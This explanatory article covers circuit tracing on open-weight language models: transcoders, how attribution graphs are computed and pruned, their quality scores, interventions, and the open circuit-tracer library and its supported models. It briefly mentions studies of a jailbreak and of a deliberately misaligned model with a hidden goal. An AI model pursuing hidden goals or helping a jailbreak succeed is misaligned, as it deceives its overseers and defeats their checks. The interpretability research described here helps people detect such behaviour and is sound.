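# Open replications of circuit tracing on open-weight language models

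## What is circuit tracing, and why did it need open models to be checked?

Circuit tracing is a technique for working out how a language model arrived at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. The technique takes a prompt and the model's next word and produces a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through intermediate steps, many of which a person can label, to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and demonstrated it on Anthropic models that nobody outside the company can download. Two months later Anthropic released free software that runs the technique on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, inspect and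 alter. Outsiders' first-hand knowledge of circuit tracing all comes from open-weight models.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates which token comes next. To write a sentence, it repeats this step, adding each chosen token to its input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. At every position, it gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, and these weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much information it copies from each. The MLP processes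 each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a non-linear function to it, so a neuron can respond strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others.

Both parts add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A much later layer can use what an early layer added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

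### From neurons to features

It is hard to explain a model's output by listing its active neurons and the connections between them, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that one cause is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons often have non-zero values, which makes it hard to decide when one is really active.

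Interpretability researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse dictionary, that re-expresses the model's activity in units which are easier to read. Hanna and colleagues define it with two equations. Let *h* be the vector of *d* numbers that the dictionary reads at some point in the model, and *h′* the vector it has to predict. The dictionary first encodes:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

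and then decodes:

$$\tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The vector *z* has *n* entries, where *n* is much larger than *d*, often by a factor of 32 or more. The function *f* rules out negative values. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU, which Anthropic used, sets everything below a threshold to zero. Top-k keeps only the *k* largest entries.

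Each entry of *z* is a feature. The entry's value on a given token is the feature's activation, and the corresponding column of the decoder matrix is its fixed output direction. The dictionary's prediction is the sum of the active features' output directions, each scaled by the feature's activation, plus the offset. Training minimises the prediction error while keeping the number of active features low, usually through a penalty. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

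Sparsity gives researchers reason to hope that a feature stands for one concept, but doesn't guarantee it. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking at the tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong. Addition is a rare domain where researchers can check a feature against every possible input, and there Ameisen and colleagues found several of their own mistakes. For example, they had thought a feature stood for "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Features can also be narrower than the concepts that interest people. The same researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

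### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the more familiar kind of dictionary, reconstructs the vector it reads, so its features describe what the model represents at one point. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features imitate the MLP's computation and the transcoder can replace the MLP. The main advantage for tracing is that this replacement removes the MLP's non-linear step from the path between features. Once attention is held fixed, an earlier feature's direct influence on a later feature's input can be calculated using only multiplication and addition.

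A per-layer transcoder (PLT) handles one layer: it reads the input of the MLP at layer 5, say, and predicts the output of the MLP at layer 5. A model with twenty layers needs twenty of them. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) each feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it contributes to the predicted MLP output of that layer and of every later one. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, the prediction for layer ℓ is

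$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. The predicted output at layer 5 is then a sum of contributions from features at layers 1 to 5. The price is size. For the same number of features a CLT has roughly half as many times more decoder parameters as the model has layers, so about ten times more in a twenty-layer model.

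Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Ameisen and colleagues compare the two on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With PLTs, the graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next in a higher layer. The CLT collapses this chain into features at layer 1 that act directly on all later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain, but it may misrepresent the model. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other layer by layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. If the original model does work that way, the CLT graph is simpler but misdescribes the process. Two sound transcoders can therefore give differently shaped graphs for the same model and prompt.

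### Replacement models and error nodes

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with trained transcoders gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but computes its MLP outputs from features. It only roughly matches the original, and small inaccuracies add up because each layer's errors feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models' most likely next tokens on prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. With their largest CLT for a small research model, the two agreed in about half the cases.

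To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the plain replacement model in two ways. First, the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its vectors between steps, are frozen at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. Second, wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, the local replacement model adds the difference back in. As a result, its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's.

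This equality holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are any good. It would hold even for a useless transcoder, with very large corrections. The graph therefore includes the corrections, as error nodes. An error node feeds into later steps but has no inputs and no interpretation; it shows only how much the transcoder failed to explain at that point. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

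An attribution graph, the end product of circuit tracing, maps the direct influences among input tokens, features, error nodes and output logits inside this local replacement model. The original model may work differently, so researchers test the graph by intervening on the original. They set chosen features to new values, apply the resulting change to the model's internal activity, and observe what happens to later features and to the output. Across many such perturbations, Ameisen and colleagues found reasonable agreement one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the predicted and actual changes (1 would mean the same direction). The agreement got much worse over many layers. A graph therefore provides hypotheses, and testing them requires the ability to change the model's internal activity.

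### What Anthropic published in March 2025

Two papers appeared on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model called 18L, with CLTs of between 300,000 and 10 million features. Its worked examples are simple: an acronym, a fact about Michael Jordan and a two-digit sum. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, with a CLT of 30 million features. Its ten case studies cover multi-step reasoning, planning in poems, multilingual circuits, addition, medical diagnosis, the recognition of known and unknown names (and the hallucinations that result from errors in it), refusals, a jailbreak, the faithfulness of written reasoning, and the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model. The last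 used a specially trained variant of Claude and a separate CLT of 10 million features.

The public announcement, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), presented the work as a kind of microscope and acknowledged that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as success stories and a biased sample, and offer them as existence proofs, evidence that a certain mechanism operates in a certain context in this one model, with no guarantee beyond it. They also put most weight on interventions that change the model's output, because their intervention method guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features.

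### Why outsiders could not repeat the studies

The results are a selected set of successes with hand-made labels, so other people ought to check them. Doing so requires access to the model's internals, which a chat window doesn't provide. Training a transcoder requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP in the model over many tokens (about 16 billion for the largest Haiku run). Computing a graph requires gradients through the model's layers, and an intervention overwrites the model's activity in the middle of a computation. Anthropic sells access to Claude's outputs but has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku or 18L, or the CLTs trained on them.

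It did publish advice on training CLTs, a description of how to prune the graphs, the code for the graph viewer, and interactive versions of the graphs in the papers. A sceptical reader could open one of the interactive graphs and judge whether a label fitted its feature, but could not generate a graph for a prompt of their own, and so could not find out what the other three quarters look like.

Ameisen and colleagues evidently expected others to move to different models, because they estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. Training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor from Nvidia, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. A university group could manage the smaller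 job, but Hanna and colleagues report that no public implementation of the tracing algorithm existed when they started on their library. Anthropic made their work public on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which presented a library for open-weight models. Its Gemma graphs used transcoders from GemmaScope, an existing public collection.

### Three things that "replication" can mean

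Rerunning the original experiment would mean using the same model, transcoders and prompts to see whether the reported results come out again. It would also show whether a second analyst, given the same graph, groups and labels the features in the same way. They might not, because the grouping is done by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no method that was good enough. Only Anthropic can run this check or let someone else run it.

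Re-implementing the method means writing new code from its published description and checking whether it produces sensible graphs. The best test is a mechanism that is already understood, because a failure would then point to a problem with the method or the new code. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from Goodfire, an interpretability company outside Anthropic, takes this approach.

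A conceptual replication takes a claim about one model and tests it on another using the same kind of method. Hanna and colleagues did this by running Gemma 2 2B on some of the prompts from the Haiku study, or close variants of them. All the open work consists of re-implementations and conceptual replications, and some of it is not independent of Anthropic, which made the original claims. Hanna and Piotrowski built the library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their two co-authors are Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the March papers.

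A claim about one model is hard to test on another because a different result can have several causes. Suppose an open-weight model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph shows no internal step that stands for Texas. A smaller model could have memorised the answer and not need the step. The transcoders could also have missed it, because a concept without its own feature ends up in an error node. The larger CLT that Hanna and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features, against 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Or the claim may be true of one prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku and of little else. That would not contradict Lindsey and colleagues, who claimed only an existence proof, but it would limit how far one may generalise from their case.

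With an open model, researchers can tell some of these possibilities apart. They can check that the model gives the right answer, then see how much of the graph runs through error nodes, then repeat the trace with a different set of transcoders on the same model. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has both PLTs and CLTs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, outsiders can see the model's answers and the error nodes in the graphs that Anthropic published, but they cannot repeat a trace with different transcoders.

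Finding a Texas step in Gemma 2 2B would be good evidence that such steps are not peculiar to Claude, but rather indirect evidence about Claude itself. Both graphs also come from the same method and share its limitations. The clearest example is that the method freezes attention patterns, so neither graph explains why the model attended where it did. If that was the important part of the computation, the two graphs will match even though both leave it out.

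## How is an attribution graph computed?

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes a graph by running the model once on the prompt and recording its internal activity. It then works backwards from the predicted word to measure how strongly each recorded item affected each later one. Hanna and colleagues took the algorithm from Ameisen and colleagues, so Anthropic computed its graphs of Claude in nearly the same way, with some different settings.

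### Recording one run

During the run, the library records the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators (the divisors that rescale the model's vectors) and the activation of every transcoder feature at every token. Each feature gets one node for every token position where it is active, so a feature active on three tokens gets three nodes and an inactive feature gets none. The graph also has an error node for each layer at each position and a node for each input token.

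It then selects the outputs to explain. By default, these are the ten most likely next tokens or the smallest number of top tokens that covers 0.95 of the probability, whichever is fewer. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.96, the graph has a single output node. A user can instead choose a more specific output, such as the difference between two tokens' logits, which helps explain why the model gave one answer a higher probability than another.

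### The weight of an edge

An edge runs from a source *s* to a target *t*. Its weight is the source's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight is the amount by which the target's input changes for each unit of the source's activation. It depends on what the source writes, how the model carries that to the target's layer and position, and what the target reads there. For a per-layer transcoder, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a formula with one factor for each of these, which in simplified notation is

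$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top}\, J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the source feature's output direction, from the decoder, and $e_t$ is the list of encoder weights with which the target feature reads the residual stream. Between them stands $J_{s \to t}$, the frozen Jacobian. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, and this one gives the change in each number of the residual stream at the target for a small change in each number at the source.

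Ameisen and colleagues write the Jacobian as a sum over all routes from source to target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, one of the units in an attention layer that copy information between positions. The head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by its attention weight for that pair of positions. No route goes through an MLP, because the transcoder features replace the MLPs. An effect that passes through an intermediate feature appears as two edges, one into that feature and one out of it.

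A cross-layer transcoder feature writes at several layers, so its virtual weight adds up one such product for every layer from its own to the last one before the target:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{s,\ell \to t}\, e_t$$

Input tokens and error nodes have no activation, so their vectors replace $a_s d_s$. For an output node, the weights that turn the residual stream into its token's logit replace $e_t$.

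With everything non-linear frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation (constant offsets aside), which is its value before the function *f* cuts off small or negative numbers. The contributions the library computes are exact, but only because attention is frozen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has an activation of 4, that one attention head gives the Dallas token a weight of 0.5, and that each unit the head delivers adds 0.6 to the target's input. The edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the feature's activation is halved, the formula gives 0.6. In the original model, however, the Dallas feature may also affect the weight the head gives to the Dallas token. If that weight drops to 0.25 when the feature weakens, the true contribution is 2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Attention weights come from a non-linear formula that makes them sum to a fixed total across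 positions, so effects that run through them are not proportional to the source and do not simply add up across sources. The same is true of effects that run through the normalisation denominators, which depend on the size of the whole vector.

The graph therefore leaves out any influence a feature has by redirecting attention. Anthropic's researchers later introduced a way to also trace attention, in an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

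### One backward pass per target

The library computes all the edges into a target with a single backward pass, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges and computing each one separately would take far too long. The pass starts from the target's encoder weights, at the target's layer and position, and carries them back through the frozen model. At each earlier layer and position, this gives a vector that measures how much a change there would move the target. The library multiplies that vector by what each source wrote there to get the edges. Gradients must not flow through the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, the MLP outputs or the feature activations, as the appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. Otherwise, direct effects would be mixed with effects that pass through other features.

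Hanna and colleagues describe two earlier methods. Researchers first switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model to see what changed. They later replaced the reruns with gradient-based estimates, which were faster but of lower quality.

The results go into a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source. The number of active features and the number of backward passes both grow in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the matrix grows with the square of that length and soon no longer fits in memory. The library therefore limits how many feature nodes it processes. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for a copy of the library on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes and a default batch of 256 backward passes, so a graph that reaches the limit takes about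 thirty batches. With a hundred active features per token, the order of magnitude that Ameisen and colleagues report for their own transcoders, a prompt of 75 tokens would already reach the limit.

To keep the 7,500 most influential features, the algorithm must estimate influence before it has computed all the edges. Ameisen and colleagues start from the output. They compute the edges into the output nodes, use those edges to estimate which features have the most influence, compute the edges into those features, and estimate again with the larger graph. Each estimate treats features that the algorithm has not yet processed as errors. The algorithm stops when it has processed 7,500 features.

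### From direct effects to total influence

A direct effect is often a poor guide to a feature's importance, because the feature may act mainly through others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore define a node's influence by adding up every path from that node to the output. They first replace each weight in the matrix by its absolute value, and then divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to every target add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix *A*. An entry of *A* is the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source. An entry of *A*² is the total strength of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and *A*³ does the same for three-step paths. Total influence is the sum

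$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series always comes to an end, because edges only run from earlier parts of the computation to later ones and a path cannot go round in a circle. The formula on the right gives the same answer without listing any paths. If the graph has several output nodes, the algorithm averages their rows of *B*, weighted by the probability of each token.

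A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas has one input token, two features, one output and a single node that holds all the errors.

| Target | From the token Dallas | From "Texas" | From "say Austin" | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.8 | none | none | 0.2 |
| "say Austin" feature | 0.3 | 0.5 | none | 0.2 |
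| Austin (output) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |

Dallas reaches the output along four paths:

- directly, with strength 0.10;
- through "say Austin" alone, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18;
- through "Texas" alone, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24;
- through "Texas" and then "say Austin", 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Dallas has a total influence of 0.76. The "Texas" feature has an influence of 0.3 directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.60. Error reaches the output through "say Austin" alone (0.12), "Texas" alone (0.06) and both (0.06), for a total of 0.24. The influences of Dallas and error sum to exactly 1 because they are the only nodes without inputs, so all influence starts at one of them. Of the 0.76 from Dallas, 0.48 passes through "Texas". The remaining 0.28 bypasses it, and such shortcuts also occur in the real graph for Gemma 2 2B.

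Influence is computed from absolute values, so a feature that pushes the model away from "Austin" counts as much as one that pushes equally hard towards it. Everything that depends on the influence numbers ignores direction too. The graph keeps the signed weights, so an analyst can still see which features suppress the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence is a good measure of importance in the original model. They switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with what happened to the second when they switched off the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

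### Pruning

A raw graph is too large to read. The library prunes it with the same influence numbers, nodes first and edges afterwards.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the smallest set of top nodes that holds a given share of the total, 80% by default. In the example, the influences are 0.76, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.24, which add up to 2.20. The top two nodes hold 62% of that and the top three hold 89%, so the algorithm keeps Dallas, "Texas" and "say Austin" and drops the error node. To score the edges, it multiplies each normalised weight by the influence of the edge's target, or by the target's probability if it is an output node. It then keeps the top edges that hold 98% of the total score. The algorithm may therefore drop a strong edge into an unimportant feature but keep a weaker edge into an important one.

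Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. With these settings a graph typically loses about nine tenths of its nodes and all but one in 500 of its edges. For one of their prompts, which asks for an acronym, they published the same graph at four node thresholds, along with its completeness score (explained below):

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
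|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can read a graph with 55 nodes in an afternoon, but it explains noticeably less than the one with 236. Besides pruning, one can get a small graph by training sparser transcoders. In a joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode compared the two methods on GPT-2, a small older model. They recommend training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning down to that size.

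### The replacement and completeness scores

Two numbers summarise how much of the computation a graph traces through features and how much disappears into error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens and not to error nodes. In the example it is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.24) = 0.76. The completeness score takes each node's inputs separately, works out what fraction comes from something other than an error node, and averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1 and no error input. "Texas" and "say Austin" each have a weight of 0.60 and get 0.8 of their input from non-error nodes. So the completeness score is

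$$\frac{1 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6 + 0.6} = \frac{1.96}{2.2} \approx 0.89$$

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes completeness as local and replacement as global, which explains why the same graph scores 0.89 on completeness and 0.76 on replacement. Completeness gives partial credit at every node. Replacement counts only paths that trace back to the input without reaching an error node, so errors build up along the path. In a simple chain where each node gets a fifth of its input from error, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. Replacement is 0.8 for one step, 0.64 for two and about 0.21 for seven.

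This puts per-layer transcoders at a disadvantage on the replacement score, since their graphs have longer paths. On one of the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues traced in their 18-layer model, a PLT graph and a CLT graph had almost the same completeness scores, 0.78 and 0.80, but replacement scores of 0.37 and 0.61. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a model and then traced the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on neighbouring prompts. The replacement score is therefore the more sensitive sign that a set of transcoders no longer fits the model.

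The treatment of pruned nodes greatly affects the scores. Before computing them, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add the output of every feature they remove to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing the "Texas" feature from the example turns its contributions into error, so "say Austin" now gets 0.3 of its input from Dallas and 0.7 from error, and the output gets 0.3 from error. The replacement score falls from 0.76 to 0.28, which is the strength of the shortcuts, and completeness falls from 0.89 to 0.55, even though the underlying model and transcoders are the same.

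*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graph explorer, gives credit only for the features an analyst has grouped when it scores the analyst's subgraph. A low score may mean that the transcoders are poor or that the analyst left out an important feature. Subgraph scores are not comparable with scores for the unpruned graph.

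A high score does not show that anyone can understand the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's own neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the MLP exactly and leave no error. Yet researchers adopted transcoders to avoid using neurons as units. Scores are also only comparable between dictionaries with a similar number of active features per token (L0). In the comparison of four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the second-highest replacement score although it was the worst at reconstructing MLP outputs. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring design, and the extra features gave influence more paths around the error nodes.

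### Testing the graph on the original model

Both scores come from the local replacement model, so testing a graph still requires interventions on the original model. In *circuit-tracer*, an intervention specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation, such as setting feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to 5.0. The library returns the new logits and feature activations. This doesn't require a graph, so users can also test features found in other ways.

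Ameisen and colleagues warn that changing a feature by adding its output direction at every layer it writes to, as the model runs, may count the same effect twice. The change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, so adding the layer 3 contribution on top would exaggerate it. The alternative is to fix in advance what the MLPs will output over some range of layers. The library offers three kinds of patching, which differ in how much of the model can respond to the change.

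| Kind of patching | MLP outputs within the chosen layers | MLP outputs in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-effect | Stay at their original values, apart from the change itself, in every layer of the model | There are no later layers |
| Constrained | Stay at their original values, apart from the change itself | The original model computes them afresh |
| Iterative (the library's default) | The transcoders recompute their features layer by layer, so a changed feature can alter later ones | The original model computes them afresh |

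Suppose "Texas" sits at layer 10 and "say Austin" at layer 18 in the invented example, and an analyst suppresses "Texas". Under direct-effect patching, this affects the output only through the direct edge from "Texas", because the MLP at layer 18 still writes what it wrote before, even though "say Austin" receives less input. Constrained patching of layers 10 to 14 leaves the MLP at layer 18 free to respond. If the graph is right, that MLP now promotes Austin less, and the output falls along both the direct and indirect paths. Extending the range to layer 20 fixes the MLP at layer 18 again and closes the indirect path. Iterative patching over the same range keeps the indirect path open, because the library recomputes "say Austin" from its reduced input and passes on the result.

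Iterative patching captures knock-on effects, but it computes them with the transcoders, and each round of encoding and decoding adds errors that can cascade. Effects within the patched range also depend on the replacement model, which is the model under test. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it limits indirect effects, which makes the intervention simpler and more precise. Hanna and colleagues also used constrained patching, over layers 16 to 21, when they tested the real Dallas graph on Gemma 2 2B.

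Some successful predictions don't count as evidence because the method guarantees them. An edge is a fixed linear effect of one feature on the input of another. If the analyst changes the first feature while freezing attention patterns and fixing the MLPs up to the second, the second must change by the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free". Direct-effect patching, which fixes every MLP, can therefore confirm that the library computed the edges correctly but cannot test how the model responds. Predictions about later effects are more informative: if A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A should weaken C and lower the probability of the word. Ameisen and colleagues measured the 0.72 correlation between features with constrained patching and frozen attention, so some of it must also come from guaranteed effects.

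The analyst also has to choose a range of layers and a strength, and either choice can determine whether a test succeeds. A range that ends too early leaves out some of a cross-layer feature's output, while one that ends too late holds fixed the features that should carry the effect. In the acronym graph, features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through other features at layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approached the last layer.

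Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, so Anthropic researchers usually set features to a negative multiple of their original value, sometimes a large one. In the acronym graph, the step "say _A" (the underscore stands for any letter) is a single feature. Setting it to −1 times its original activation had only a minor effect on the acronym's logit, but −5 times had a visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. For each group of features, they also try several end layers and use the one with the largest effect on the output, which makes it easier to get a result that agrees with the graph.

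## What was released, by whom, and what can an outsider run?

The release of 29 May 2025 included the *circuit-tracer* library, by the Anthropic Fellows Hanna and Piotrowski, and a graph explorer on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of open-weight models. Decode Research, which runs the site, built the explorer. Anthropic also published a notebook of worked examples on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, along with some graphs that nobody had analysed yet and an invitation to outsiders to look for interesting circuits in them.

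### From the first release to late 2026

The first version supported only per-layer transcoders, although Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in its own studies. Version 0.2.0 added CLT support in August 2025. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, announced it along with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). An update to the explorer at the same time let users trace Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and run interventions on Gemma 2 2B directly from the graph.

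Hanna and colleagues presented the library in November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Their main engineering advance was tracing models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. A set of transcoders often takes up far more memory than the model it imitates, so the library leaves the decoder weights on disk and loads them onto the graphics processor (GPU) only when it needs them. This kept the memory use of a replacement model close to that of the original.

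In the same month the explorer began to show replacement and completeness scores below each graph. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* also announced a "Remix" button that lets a user edit a prompt and trace it again. For Gemma 2 2B, the user can also switch between PLTs and CLTs when retracing. An outsider who suspects that the transcoders caused a missing step can now check this in the browser.

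Until then most users had run models through TransformerLens, a package that re-implements popular models so that researchers can read and change their internal activity. The library paper also describes a second engine, NNsight, which works on any language model from Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open-weight models. To use a new model, the user has to write a short mapping that specifies where its parts are. Hanna and colleagues call NNsight experimental and slower than TransformerLens. The library added NNsight in version 0.3.1, which *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced in January 2026. That version also added circuit tracing for Gemma 3, using transcoders from Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

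Support for Top-K transcoders followed in April 2026. Researchers at Meta had trained a set for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the library could not load it. Users at first had to install a modified copy of the library, according to the set's Hugging Face page, *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Hanna and Zheng Zhao of Meta then added the feature to the library itself.

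The tools still worked in late 2026. In July, Neuronpedia thanked Hanna for keeping the library up to date. In August, Lin (2026) wrote in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the site now ran its circuit tracing on its own new software for reading and changing models. Neuronpedia has checked that software against other engines on more than 50 models. A local installation still runs the model through TransformerLens or NNsight, so graphs from the library and the explorer may have small numerical differences.

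In November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page still featured the Circuit Tracer, and its menu dated the tool's latest update to April. The site also hosted newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, but the dictionaries it listed for them were sparse autoencoders, which *circuit-tracer* cannot use because it needs transcoders.

### Models and hardware

Someone without a GPU can use the explorer or Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks in a browser. Colab's free tier includes a GPU with 15 GB of memory, and Hanna and colleagues ran attribution, visualisation and intervention for Gemma 2 2B within that limit. For a local installation, they recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The library is designed to run with the whole model on a single GPU.

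| Model | Transcoders | Who trained them | Where an outsider can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLTs | Google DeepMind (GemmaScope) | Explorer, free Colab, own GPU |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features | Hanna and colleagues | Explorer, own GPU |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PLTs and CLTs | Hanna and colleagues | Own GPU |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | PLTs | Hanna and colleagues | Explorer (4B only), own GPU |
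| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Top-K PLTs | Meta researchers | Own GPU |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | PLTs | Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | Explorer, own GPU with NNsight |
| GPT-OSS 20B, from OpenAI | CLTs | Unclear; the files are in the same Hugging Face account as the Fellows' CLTs | Own GPU |

The GPT-OSS row has the weakest support. The library paper covers the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 rows, and Neuronpedia's announcements cover Gemma 3 and the Meta transcoders. GPT-OSS appears only on the PyPI package page. That page credits Hanna and colleagues for the software, but a GitHub user called Caerii owns it and publishes the package from a fork, a separate copy of the project. The usual command to install *circuit-tracer* therefore installs Caerii's package (version 0.5.0), whereas Hanna and colleagues recommend installing from the project's GitHub repository.

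The 40 GB recommendation dates from before Gemma 3 support. At the common two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 27B version alone take up about 54 GB. Gemma 3 requires NNsight, which could not move parts of the model off the GPU during attribution when Hanna and colleagues described it. Most people with a single consumer GPU therefore cannot run the largest model in the table, but a university group that can rent a bigger GPU can.

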